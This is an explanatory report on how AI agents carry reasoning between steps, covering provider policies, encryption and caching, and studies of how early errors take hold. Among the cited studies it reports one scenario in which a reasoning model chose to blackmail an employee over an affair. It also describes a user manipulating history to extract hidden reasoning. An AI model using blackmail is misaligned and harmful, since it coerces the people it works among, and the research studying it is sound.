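# Persistent reasoning in AI agents and the compounding of errors

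## How an agent carries its reasoning from one step to the next

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and continues until the task is complete. Many agents now receive their own earlier reasoning again on each pass through the loop, a practice that OpenAI calls persisted reasoning. This saves the model from working out the same thing twice, but it also means that a wrong conclusion from an early pass is part of the model's input on every later one. That raises the question of whether such conclusions become harder to correct, and whether an aim that the model never disclosed to its user could carry over in the same text. The answers also matter to people who supervise agents, because the written reasoning is one of the places they check for problems.

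A step is one pass through the loop, made up of a piece of reasoning, an action and its result. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, and it can contain many steps. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer MiniMax describes agents that write code and office documents "across hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps". Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in its Claude models, also counts a whole series of tool calls and results as one assistant turn, which ends only when the model has completed its response.

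The context is the text a model receives when producing its next output. It consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, user messages, earlier actions and their results, and sometimes earlier reasoning. A model's context window is the maximum length of its context, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while thinking, before it acts or answers.

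### A sales report with wrong totals

Suppose a retailer's nightly sales report shows totals that are too high, and an analyst asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. At step 1, the agent opens the report script, which loads the day's orders, converts foreign sales into dollars and adds everything up. At step 2, it compares yesterday's total with the payment records and finds that the report is 4% too high, with nearly all of the excess in the European orders. At step 3, the agent reasons that European orders are the ones that go through currency conversion, concludes that the exchange rate caused the error, and edits the conversion file to take its rates from another source. It leaves a comment in the code saying that the old rate inflated European totals.

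The conclusion is wrong. The job that imports orders from the European shop sometimes runs twice, so the report double-counts some sales. By step 3, the agent had seen no evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, and it did not look for any.

Write r for reasoning, a for an action and o for an observation, meaning the result that comes back. With the analyst's request as u1, the run is the sequence

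u1, r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2, r3, a3, o3, …

Here r3 is the argument from European orders to exchange rates, a3 is the edit, and o3 is the message that the file has saved. At step t the model receives a context C_t and produces its reasoning and action from it:

(r_t, a_t) ~ p_θ( · | C_t )

The model draws r_t and a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the context and on the weights θ, the numbers set during training. θ has no step index because the weights stay the same at every step. The model at step 4 therefore has no record of step 3 except what C_4 contains.

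In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". The program around the model maintains continuity by sending the earlier material again. A developer can have OpenAI's servers do this by citing the identifier of the previous response, but the company still charges for all the earlier input in the chain because the model still has to process it. Servers also keep the intermediate results of processing earlier text between steps. These results depend only on the text and the model's weights, so reusing them speeds up the rereading without giving the model any new information.

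### Three policies for old reasoning

Except when they summarize their context, agents generally keep their earlier actions and observations in it, but they differ in how much of their earlier reasoning they keep. Let s be the standing instructions and tool descriptions. Suppose the agent finishes its first turn at step 5 with a5, its answer to the analyst, and the analyst's second message, u2, arrives before step 6.

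| Policy | What the model reads at step 4 | What the model reads at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strip all earlier reasoning | s, u1, a1, o1, a2, o2, a3, o3 | s, u1, a1, o1, …, a4, o4, a5, u2 |
| Keep reasoning within the current turn | s, u1, r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2, r3, a3, o3 | s, u1, a1, o1, …, a4, o4, a5, u2 |
| Keep reasoning across all turns | s, u1, r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2, r3, a3, o3 | s, u1, r1, a1, o1, …, r4, a4, o4, r5, a5, u2 |

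At step 4, the context still contains the wrong argument in r3 word for word, unless the developer strips all earlier reasoning. Even then, the error remains in the edit to the conversion file, which makes little sense unless conversion was at fault, and in a comment saying that it was. If the agent reopens that file at step 4, the comment returns in o4 as an observation, with the same standing as any other fact about the code. Stripping can even make the mistake look more certain than it was. If r3 had said that conversion was the most likely cause but duplicate orders remained possible, stripping would remove that reservation and leave only an edit that shows no doubt.

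A mistaken thought reaches later steps both through the reasoning trace and through whatever the thought caused, such as commands, edited files, test results, and messages to the user. A retention policy governs only the trace, so an experiment that deletes old reasoning does not return the agent to the state it was in before the mistake.

The next morning the analyst writes that the totals are still too high. If the agent keeps its reasoning only within a turn, it starts from the record of its actions and its statement that it corrected the exchange rate. If it keeps reasoning across turns, it also has r3, and can notice that it never tested the step from "European" to "exchange rate". But it can just as easily treat r3 as settled and look for a second fault in the conversion code. We can't tell from the notation which happens more often.

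The table also shows that the two policies that keep reasoning differ only once the user sends another message. Within a single turn, an agent accumulates all of its reasoning under either policy, even if it works on one instruction for hours, through hundreds of steps. A provider that switches between the two policies therefore affects long conversations far more than long unattended runs.

### What the providers do

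In 2025, OpenAI usually kept a model's reasoning within a turn and dropped it afterwards. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), OpenAI's guide to o3 and o4-mini, explains that the company had trained the models to do their best in ordinary conversation without reasoning from earlier turns. The exception was tool calls, where the developer had to send the reasoning back with the tool's result. OpenAI counted the two requests as one turn.

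The same rule holds for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) instructs whoever runs the model to drop all reasoning messages once it has given a final answer, but to keep them while its last action is a tool call. Function calls may stay in the history after the reasoning is removed, as with the orphaned edit in the sales example.

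An older OpenAI interface, Chat Completions, came closer to discarding all reasoning between steps. In *Why we built the Responses API*, Coffey and Mital (2025) compared the model to a detective who keeps private notes between steps and never shows them to the client. In their analogy, a detective using Chat Completions forgets the clues on leaving the room. They wrote that reasoning survives into the next "turn", which here means the next step, because they were discussing GPT-5, and OpenAI's default for that model keeps reasoning only until the user's next message.

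That default has since changed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, still shows reasoning dropping out between turns. OpenAI introduced a setting named reasoning.context with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, all_turns includes the available reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while current_turn limits the model to reasoning from the current turn. GPT-5.6 models default to all_turns and earlier models to current_turn. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among the capabilities that the newer GPT-6 family shares with GPT-5.6, but does not name a separate default.

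OpenAI recommends all_turns when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable, and current_turn when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. Its prompting advice for GPT-5.6 also warns developers against leaving the feature on all the time, because stale reasoning can add tokens, slow the model down and "anchor the model to an outdated approach". The company that ships the feature therefore shares the worry about entrenchment. But its advice is hard to follow in a case like the sales example, where the goal stays stable and the faulty assumption seems stable to everyone involved until somebody finds the duplicate orders.

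By default, Anthropic keeps reasoning from all prior turns on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. On earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and on Haiku models through 4.5, its servers remove the reasoning from past turns even when a developer sends it back. Developers can override either default, but within a turn that uses tools, they must return every block of reasoning complete and unmodified.

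Anthropic tells developers that preserving reasoning has "no negative effect on model performance", while OpenAI tells them it can anchor a model to the wrong approach. Neither company gives a measurement with its claim. Both could be right if Anthropic means average scores and OpenAI means the minority of tasks in which the earlier approach is out of date, but operators cannot tell from the documentation how large that minority is.

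Among Chinese developers, retaining earlier reasoning has become the default or a requirement. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, distinguishes in *thinking mode* between "interleaved" thinking, which continues between tool calls, and "preserved" thinking, which carries over from previous assistant turns. Preserved thinking is on by default everywhere from GLM-5.4 onwards. For earlier models, it was on by default only in Z.AI's coding subscription service.

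Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets a stricter rule for its MiMo models. A request fails with an error if its history includes tool calls but not the reasoning that accompanied them. Xiaomi says this is because gaps in the history can weaken instruction-following and increase hallucinations (fabricated claims). It lists widely used coding agents among the affected products, including Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI.

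Xiaomi's own demonstration is weak evidence for the rule. A user asks about the weather in Beijing and then whether Shanghai is hotter, and the model's first trace after the second question refers to Beijing's temperature as already known. But that temperature, 25°C, came from a tool result, which would have stayed in the context even if all the reasoning had been removed.

Fireworks AI, which runs other developers' models for paying customers, offers a single setting with the values "disabled", "interleaved" and "preserved", which correspond to the three rows of the table. It advises customers who train a model to serve it with the same treatment of old reasoning that it had in training. How well a retention policy works depends partly on that training, because a model may handle old traces poorly if it never saw them in training, or do worse without them if it always had them. A comparison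 of policies on a single model may therefore reflect the model's familiarity with each policy more than the value of the reasoning.

### Encrypted reasoning and the history before it

With most closed models, the developer's program carries the reasoning from step to step without being able to read it. When the model finishes a step, the provider's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a string. The program stores the string and sends it back with the next request. The server then decrypts it and places the reasoning in the model's context. OpenAI returns these encrypted reasoning items by default. For customers who forbid it to store their data, OpenAI decrypts the items in memory, uses them for the next response and discards them without writing anything to disk.

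Anthropic puts the encrypted copy in a field named "signature", inside what it calls a thinking block. The block also has a text field, which contains either a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, nothing. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. If the text field was empty when the developer received the block, the server ignores anything the developer adds to it before sending the block back, and reconstructs the original reasoning from the signature. A developer therefore could not correct the sales agent by typing "conversion is not the cause" into that field.

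Coffey and Mital give three reasons for hiding the raw text: it may contain hallucinations, it may contain harmful content that the model would leave out of a final answer, and it would help competitors. But encrypting the text also limits what outsiders can check.

Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* describes a way around the encryption of Claude's reasoning. A user who altered the messages before a thinking block could induce Claude to reveal the hidden reasoning in its visible output, and others could then use that text to train a rival model. Anthropic's servers now check that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A mismatch produces an error unless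 the developer has chosen to let the server drop the affected blocks and continue. OpenAI likewise asks developers who send reasoning back to preserve the history that produced it.

These rules are meant to stop copying, but they also affect how an operator can repair a mistake. Suppose the analyst wants to undo step 3 by adding to o2 the fact that some order numbers appear twice and deleting the misleading comment from a3. Under Anthropic's check, the change to o2 invalidates r3 and all later reasoning, sound or unsound. The analyst can accept that loss or leave the history alone and append a correction at the end. Anthropic's technical page *Preserved thinking* tells developers to only add to a conversation. The model then reads the mistake before the correction, and whether the correction works depends largely on how well the model weighs one against the other.

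To remove secrets or text injected by an attacker, Anthropic says developers should delete the passage and every thinking block after the first place it appeared. The model then works without that reasoning. The same logic would apply to a false premise, since any trace written after step 3 may build on the exchange-rate theory.

Reasoning can also drop out of a run without anyone choosing to remove it. A Claude model can read thinking blocks from only some other models, and the server omits the rest without returning an error. In Anthropic's example, a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, which cannot read Fable's blocks. Opus answers without them, and they are included again when the conversation returns to Fable. Automatic routing or a fallback after a refusal can trigger such a switch mid-task. In the sales example, a different model might take step 4 with access only to the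 edit and its comment, and the original model would then resume at step 5 with r3 available again.

### Why caching makes retention cheap

A long context costs money at every step because the model has to process all of it each time. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, in which the server stores the results of processing a stretch of text and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. In an example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the first request stores 1,370 tokens in the cache and the second reads all of them back. The third changes only the amount of thinking allowed, but the server writes that value into the prompt, so it has to process all 1,370 tokens again.

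Removing old reasoning breaks the match in the same way. During the agent's first turn, the server processes u1, r1, a1, o1 and so on. If the reasoning is removed when u2 arrives, the new request reads u1, a1, o1, and it stops matching the earlier text right after the analyst's first message. OpenAI describes this effect for o4-mini, where a new turn could not make full use of the cache because the old reasoning was missing from the prompt. Cached input for that model cost 75% less than uncached input.

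Suppose, for illustration, that the history at the end of the first turn is 20,000 tokens long, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and request, 10,000 of actions and observations, and 8,000 of reasoning. At that discount, cached tokens cost a quarter of the full price, so rereading the whole history costs as much as 5,000 full-price tokens. Stripping the reasoning leaves 12,000 tokens, but only the first 2,000 still match the cache, so the next step costs the equivalent of 10,500. After that, the shorter history is also cached and costs 3,000 per step instead of 5,000, which recovers the extra cost of stripping after about three further steps. Keeping the reasoning is therefore cheaper in a conversation of short exchanges, but more expensive when each message starts a long run of work.

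Newer prices shift the balance somewhat towards keeping old reasoning. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write text into the cache, and a history that changes every turn has to be written again every turn. However, caching doesn't make the history any shorter. Anthropic advises developers to budget for retained reasoning like any other part of the conversation, because it takes up space in the context window in the same way. In a long session, it accumulates until it is cleared or replaced by a summary.

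## How an early mistake takes hold within one chain of reasoning

A language model writes a reasoning trace one token at a time and chooses each token to fit everything already in front of it. If C is the context and x_1, x_2, …, x_n are the tokens of the trace, the probability of the whole trace is

p(x_1, …, x_n | C) = p(x_1 | C) · p(x_2 | C, x_1) · … · p(x_n | C, x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model has already written. In the sales example, early in its third piece of reasoning, the agent claims that the exchange rate inflated the European totals. This makes later sentences about finding a better source of rates more probable and sentences about duplicate orders less probable, because in the text that models learn from, a writer who names a cause usually goes on to discuss it. The formula treats a claim that the model guessed the same as one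 that it checked.

The formula still allows the model to correct the mistake. It could continue with "Wait, I haven't ruled out duplicates", and training determines how probable that continuation is. If the model doesn't correct the error within the chain where it arose, the error may raise the error rate in later turns or persist despite tool results that contradict it.

### The snowballing experiments of 2023

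Snowballing occurs when a model makes further false claims that keep it consistent with an earlier one. The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, in which Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions they had written. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the correct answer was again always no.

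Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, cannot determine whether a large number is prime or trace routes through a large network while producing a single token. The opening word was therefore often a guess, which the models defended in the rest of the reply. Asked whether 9,791 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factors 13 and 751, whose product is 9,763. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 9,791 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

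ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. When the researchers presented the false claims from these explanations separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The rates varied widely between tasks. ChatGPT caught 97% of its impossible flights but only 37% of its false factors. The prime number questions also provide the weakest evidence, because a model biased towards answering "no" would wrongly say that a number isn't prime, then correctly say that the claimed factor doesn't divide it, without working out either answer. The flight and senator questions avoid this problem because the wrong answer was "yes" and catching the error required a "no".

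Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the share of wrong answers to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, but errors still snowballed within the reasoning steps. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that the model rejected when given the claim alone. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its route.

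These models date from early 2023. Later reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, so their answers no longer depend entirely on the first word. Their training data also includes many examples of reasoning that changes course, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in fine-tuning datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, though longer texts tend to contain more of any word.

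### How much the opening decides

A reasoning model can still commit early to a method or an intermediate result. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students. They used Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small models that anyone can download; the second was trained on traces written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They cut each trace at the first "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach, and called the part before the cut the first "step". A step in this sense is part of a single trace, not a pass through an agent's loop.

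They then made the model answer from that opening alone. When this early answer was wrong, the full trace was on average 40% less accurate than when it was right.

A gap like this can appear even if openings have no influence on final answers. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, its openings are right at the same rates, and the opening and final answer are independent within each question. When the two questions are pooled, the final answer is right 82% of the time after a right opening and 18% of the time after a wrong one, because most of the wrong openings come from the hard question.

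Comparing traces of the same question removes this problem. The runs share the same weights and question, so after the opening they differ only in the opening's text and in chance. Liao and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by sorting the questions into three bands according to how often the model solved them. The gap was 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest. If these figures are percentage points, difficulty alone could not produce the 43-point gap in the hardest band, where every question has a success rate between 0 and 33%.

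*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a cleaner test, because each model continued from an opening it had written itself, on questions it had shown it could solve. For each of several models, including distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, the researchers picked ten AIME questions that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They kept the first 15% of one failed response to each question and had the same model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started those questions from scratch.

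The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test used ten questions per model. The drop probably understates the effect of a bad opening, since some failed responses may have gone wrong only after the first 15%. The design also does not require the openings to contain a false statement, and a correct but unpromising method could have the same effect.

Liao and colleagues also planted an error in a correct write-up of a solution. They removed the formal statement of the answer and changed the result in the remaining text by 1 or 10, so that in one case 100 + 13 came out as 103. They then gave each model this text as its own first thought, followed by "Alternatively". The distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 94.8% with the unaltered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

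Those very large drops are measured against runs in which the unaltered text contained the right answer, so the model only had to copy it. They measure how often a model adopts the number it finds, not its accuracy without planted text. The DeepSeek model wrote only about 1,120 tokens after the wrong version and 946 after the right one, so it can rarely have reworked these competition problems from the start.

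The losses were much smaller when the researchers compared a flawed opening with no opening at all. They built a benchmark, LaBoR, from 53 competition problems. Each problem came with an opening written by the distilled 7B model, and neither that model nor its 14B sibling had reached the right answer from it. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, where 11.4 points is about six problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the strongest of the eight, showed no loss.

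### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

Zhang and colleagues had shown that a model could reject its own claim in a separate conversation. Tsui tested whether an error's survival depends on where it appears. The same error is placed either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues. The model replies that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user writes that it is 3, but when its own answer already contains "The answer is 3", it stops there without correcting the error.

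Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own answer. If a model recovers from an error 56% of the time in the user's message and 36% of the time in its own answer, its blind spot is about 0.35. The average blind spot was 0.645 across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 0.414.

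The models corrected the identical error in the other position, so lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot. Fine-tuning one 8B model on 5,306 traces that included corrections removed 76.0% on mathematical tests, even though over 98% of those traces were not about mathematics. Both results suggest that models do not learn the habit of self-correction from ordinary training data.

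Reasoning models have mostly learned to correct errors in their own answers. A 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved 88.9% of one set of problems when the error was in the user's message and 91.6% when it was in the model's own answer. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own answers 89.4% of the time with a reasoning trace and 4.5% of the time without one.

The two versions differ in more than apparent authorship. The model is midway through a passage in one and starts a new reply in the other, so Tsui limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation. An agent that receives its persisted reasoning falls somewhere between the two, because the old text is marked as the model's own but the model begins new reasoning after reading it.

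When Tsui showed models errors they had made unaided, but presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, far below the 67% and 87% in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The tasks were very different. Zhang and colleagues isolated the false claim and asked a narrow question about it, such as whether a number is divisible by 13, whereas Tsui's models had to find the error inside a solution. Tsui treats the low figure as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, since it may have missed the rest either because it lacked the knowledge or because it failed to use it.

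### When models recover from planted thoughts

Two studies planted bad thoughts in the traces of distilled DeepSeek models to see whether the models would recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that recovery was poor, while *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found it close to perfect. Comparing the two helps explain when an early mistake takes hold.

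Yang and colleagues started a model's reasoning with one of four kinds of planted text: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They tested models from 7B to 70B parameters on mathematics, science and programming. Every kind of planted text lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

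The larger models were nearly always right when asked separately whether an unrelated thought addressed the question, but they still followed that thought when it appeared in their own reasoning trace. When the models continued from the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70B model and found that in 28 it had carried on in the style of the planted text. In 29 of the 30, it paused at least once to reconsider, but only within the wrong line of thought, without detecting that it was solving the wrong problem.

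Wrong solutions to the right question most resemble an agent's ordinary mistakes, and the models had trouble judging them even when asked directly whether the solution was correct. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for complete solutions to the altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. These planted solutions were severe cases, however, because a weak 1.5B model had written them in full, including a final answer, so the tested model could go wrong just by accepting them.

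von Recum and colleagues left the model's own correct reasoning in place and disturbed it at one point, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. Among their seven kinds of disturbance were a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated chain. They tested nine models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had previously solved, and sampled eight continuations each time. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct, and most models were robust nearly everywhere. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the 1.5B model recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% after as many as five faulty steps in a row, with their own reasoning in between.

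Several features of the design make recovery easier than it would be in practice. Every model could solve the problems, and could check the faulty step against the correct reasoning before it. Some of the supposedly faulty steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number, and the step treated as wrong restates this correctly.

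Recovery was also weaker in one condition that resembles Yang and colleagues' test. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way through increased the share of robust cases by 20.5 points, so without it the models must have failed on at least a fifth of these problems.

The studies are therefore more consistent than their headlines suggest. A model usually rejects one bad sentence when the reasoning before it is sound, but if its trace begins with a long stretch of bad reasoning, it has only the question itself to check that reasoning against. The sales agent is closer to the second case, because its accurate observation about European orders supports the wrong theory as well as the right one.

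Models seem to recover from disturbances to their reasoning largely by expressing doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning before them. The share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the correct reasoning so far, the paraphrase removed much of this doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the planted errors. Eight of the nine models also wrote traces 9% to 32% longer when they corrected a faulty step.

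The evidence is weaker for newer closed models. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school word problems, with and without a false sum such as 42 + 14 = 54. The error lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B and 56 for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one point, or one more correct answer out of 100.

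The replies suggest that the models treated these solutions as someone else's work. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo". In Tsui's terms, this is closer to an error in the user's message, which is where models do best. Most providers of closed models do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning, so experimenters usually have to put the flawed thought in the prompt. When Liao and colleagues did that with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results differed from those for open models.

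### Foreign text and natural errors

Experiments with planted text may not show how a model responds to its own mistakes, because the model may be able to tell that it did not write the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that language models recognize and react to their own output after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one of its tests, researchers warned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct of a 50% chance that they had written the start of its response, and asked it to judge whether they had. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models a similar question after a conversation had ended. Both prompts draw the model's attention to possible tampering, which a model working on a mathematics problem has no particular reason to suspect.

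*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserting a model's own sentences into its reasoning with inserting text from elsewhere. In one scenario, a reasoning model could blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal an affair. The researchers inserted sentences into its trace that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences written by hand or by other models hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model write many sentences at the same point in the trace and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether.

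Sentences that the same model had written in other traces also had little effect. Authorship therefore mattered less than whether a sentence followed naturally from the text before it. If the same holds for errors, experiments with planted mistakes underestimate how strongly natural ones affect later reasoning, and von Recum and colleagues found good recovery partly because the planted sentences fit badly. But Macar and colleagues studied decisions and planted cautions, so applying their finding to factual errors is an inference. Yang and colleagues' results show that text inserted from elsewhere can mislead models too.

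The designs differ in how well they deal with foreign text and with the possibility that a bad opening merely marks a hard question:

| Experiment | Could the early text seem foreign? | Could hard questions explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, natural openings | No | Partly, though the researchers grouped questions by difficulty |
| Liao and colleagues, altered number | Only at the altered number | No |
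| Liao and colleagues, LaBoR | Yes, for most of the models | No |
| *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Tsui, planted errors | Yes | No |
| von Recum and colleagues | Yes, at the disturbance | No |

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* is the only one of these studies that avoids both problems. The drop of nearly 20 points it reports is the best available estimate of how much a poor opening lowers the score of a model that could have solved the problem. The estimate comes from tests of models with at most 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics.

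Macar and colleagues used a related design to track how a mistake develops. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor favours answer B. From 40 questions, they took traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 answers. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace.

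The more of the hinted trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to turn back, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. A wrong conclusion can therefore take hold even when the trace contains no plainly false sentence for the model or a reader to correct.

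Researchers can also study the errors a model makes on its own, without planting any. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to record what Qwen3-8B had established at each point in logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems, and to check every new deduction against it. The model's own checks seldom caught a deduction that its earlier results did not support. Traces with such a deduction had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same kind of task. The comparison does not hold the individual question fixed, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

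When the model dropped a promising line of reasoning, it typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before returning to it, but its odds of a wrong answer were almost the same as usual. On these tasks, at least, the model could recover from a detour far more easily than from a false result that it went on to use.

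## How errors in earlier turns raise the rate of later errors

When an agent works for a hundred steps, its reasoning at any step may build on a mistake from an earlier one. How often the task fails depends on how often the agent makes new errors, how often it corrects old ones, and whether errors already in the context make new ones more likely. The simplest calculation of the failure rate includes only how often the agent makes new errors.

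### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes with that probability:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an overall success rate of s = 0.5, an agent can handle a task of 69 steps if its per-step accuracy is p = 0.99, and 693 steps if p = 0.999. The second agent can handle a task ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

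Real agents do correct some of their mistakes. A model with two states allows for this. At any step, the agent's work is either sound or rests on a mistake. If it is sound, the agent makes a new error with probability e. If it rests on a mistake, the agent corrects it with probability r, the recovery rate. Let m_t be the share of runs in the mistaken state after step t. Then

m_{t+1} = m_t · (1 − r) + (1 − m_t) · e

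The share settles when as many runs enter the mistaken state as leave it, which happens at m = e / (e + r). With e = 0.01, the results are:

| Recovery rate r | Average length of a mistake | Runs in a mistaken state after 100 steps | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 32% | 33% |
| 0 | Until the run ends | 63% | 100% |

Cutting the recovery rate by a factor of ten makes the long-run share seven times as large, even though the agent starts no more errors than before.

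Persisted reasoning may lower e, the rate of new errors, by saving repeated work. It may also lower or raise r, the rate of recovery, depending on whether the agent relies on its old argument or finds the gap in it. The long-run share of mistaken runs depends only on the ratio of r to e, so keeping reasoning lowers that share if it cuts e by a larger factor than it cuts r. If it halved e from 0.01 to 0.005 but lowered r from 0.2 to 0.02, the share would rise from 4.8% to 20%.

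In the model, e and r are still fixed. If past errors in the context raise e, or if old mistakes become harder to correct, results on long tasks will be worse than those in the table.

### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so easy that lack of knowledge or poor planning could not explain a failure. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model replied with the running total of the named words' numbers, without writing any reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

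All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. In separate tests, the models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly, so the difficulty was keeping the running total up to date.

A wrong total carries forward even if the model adds correctly from then on. To separate inherited errors from new ones, the researchers scored each turn on whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the conversation went on, whereas a constant error rate would have kept it flat.

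Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from the errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which was the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further fall self-conditioning.

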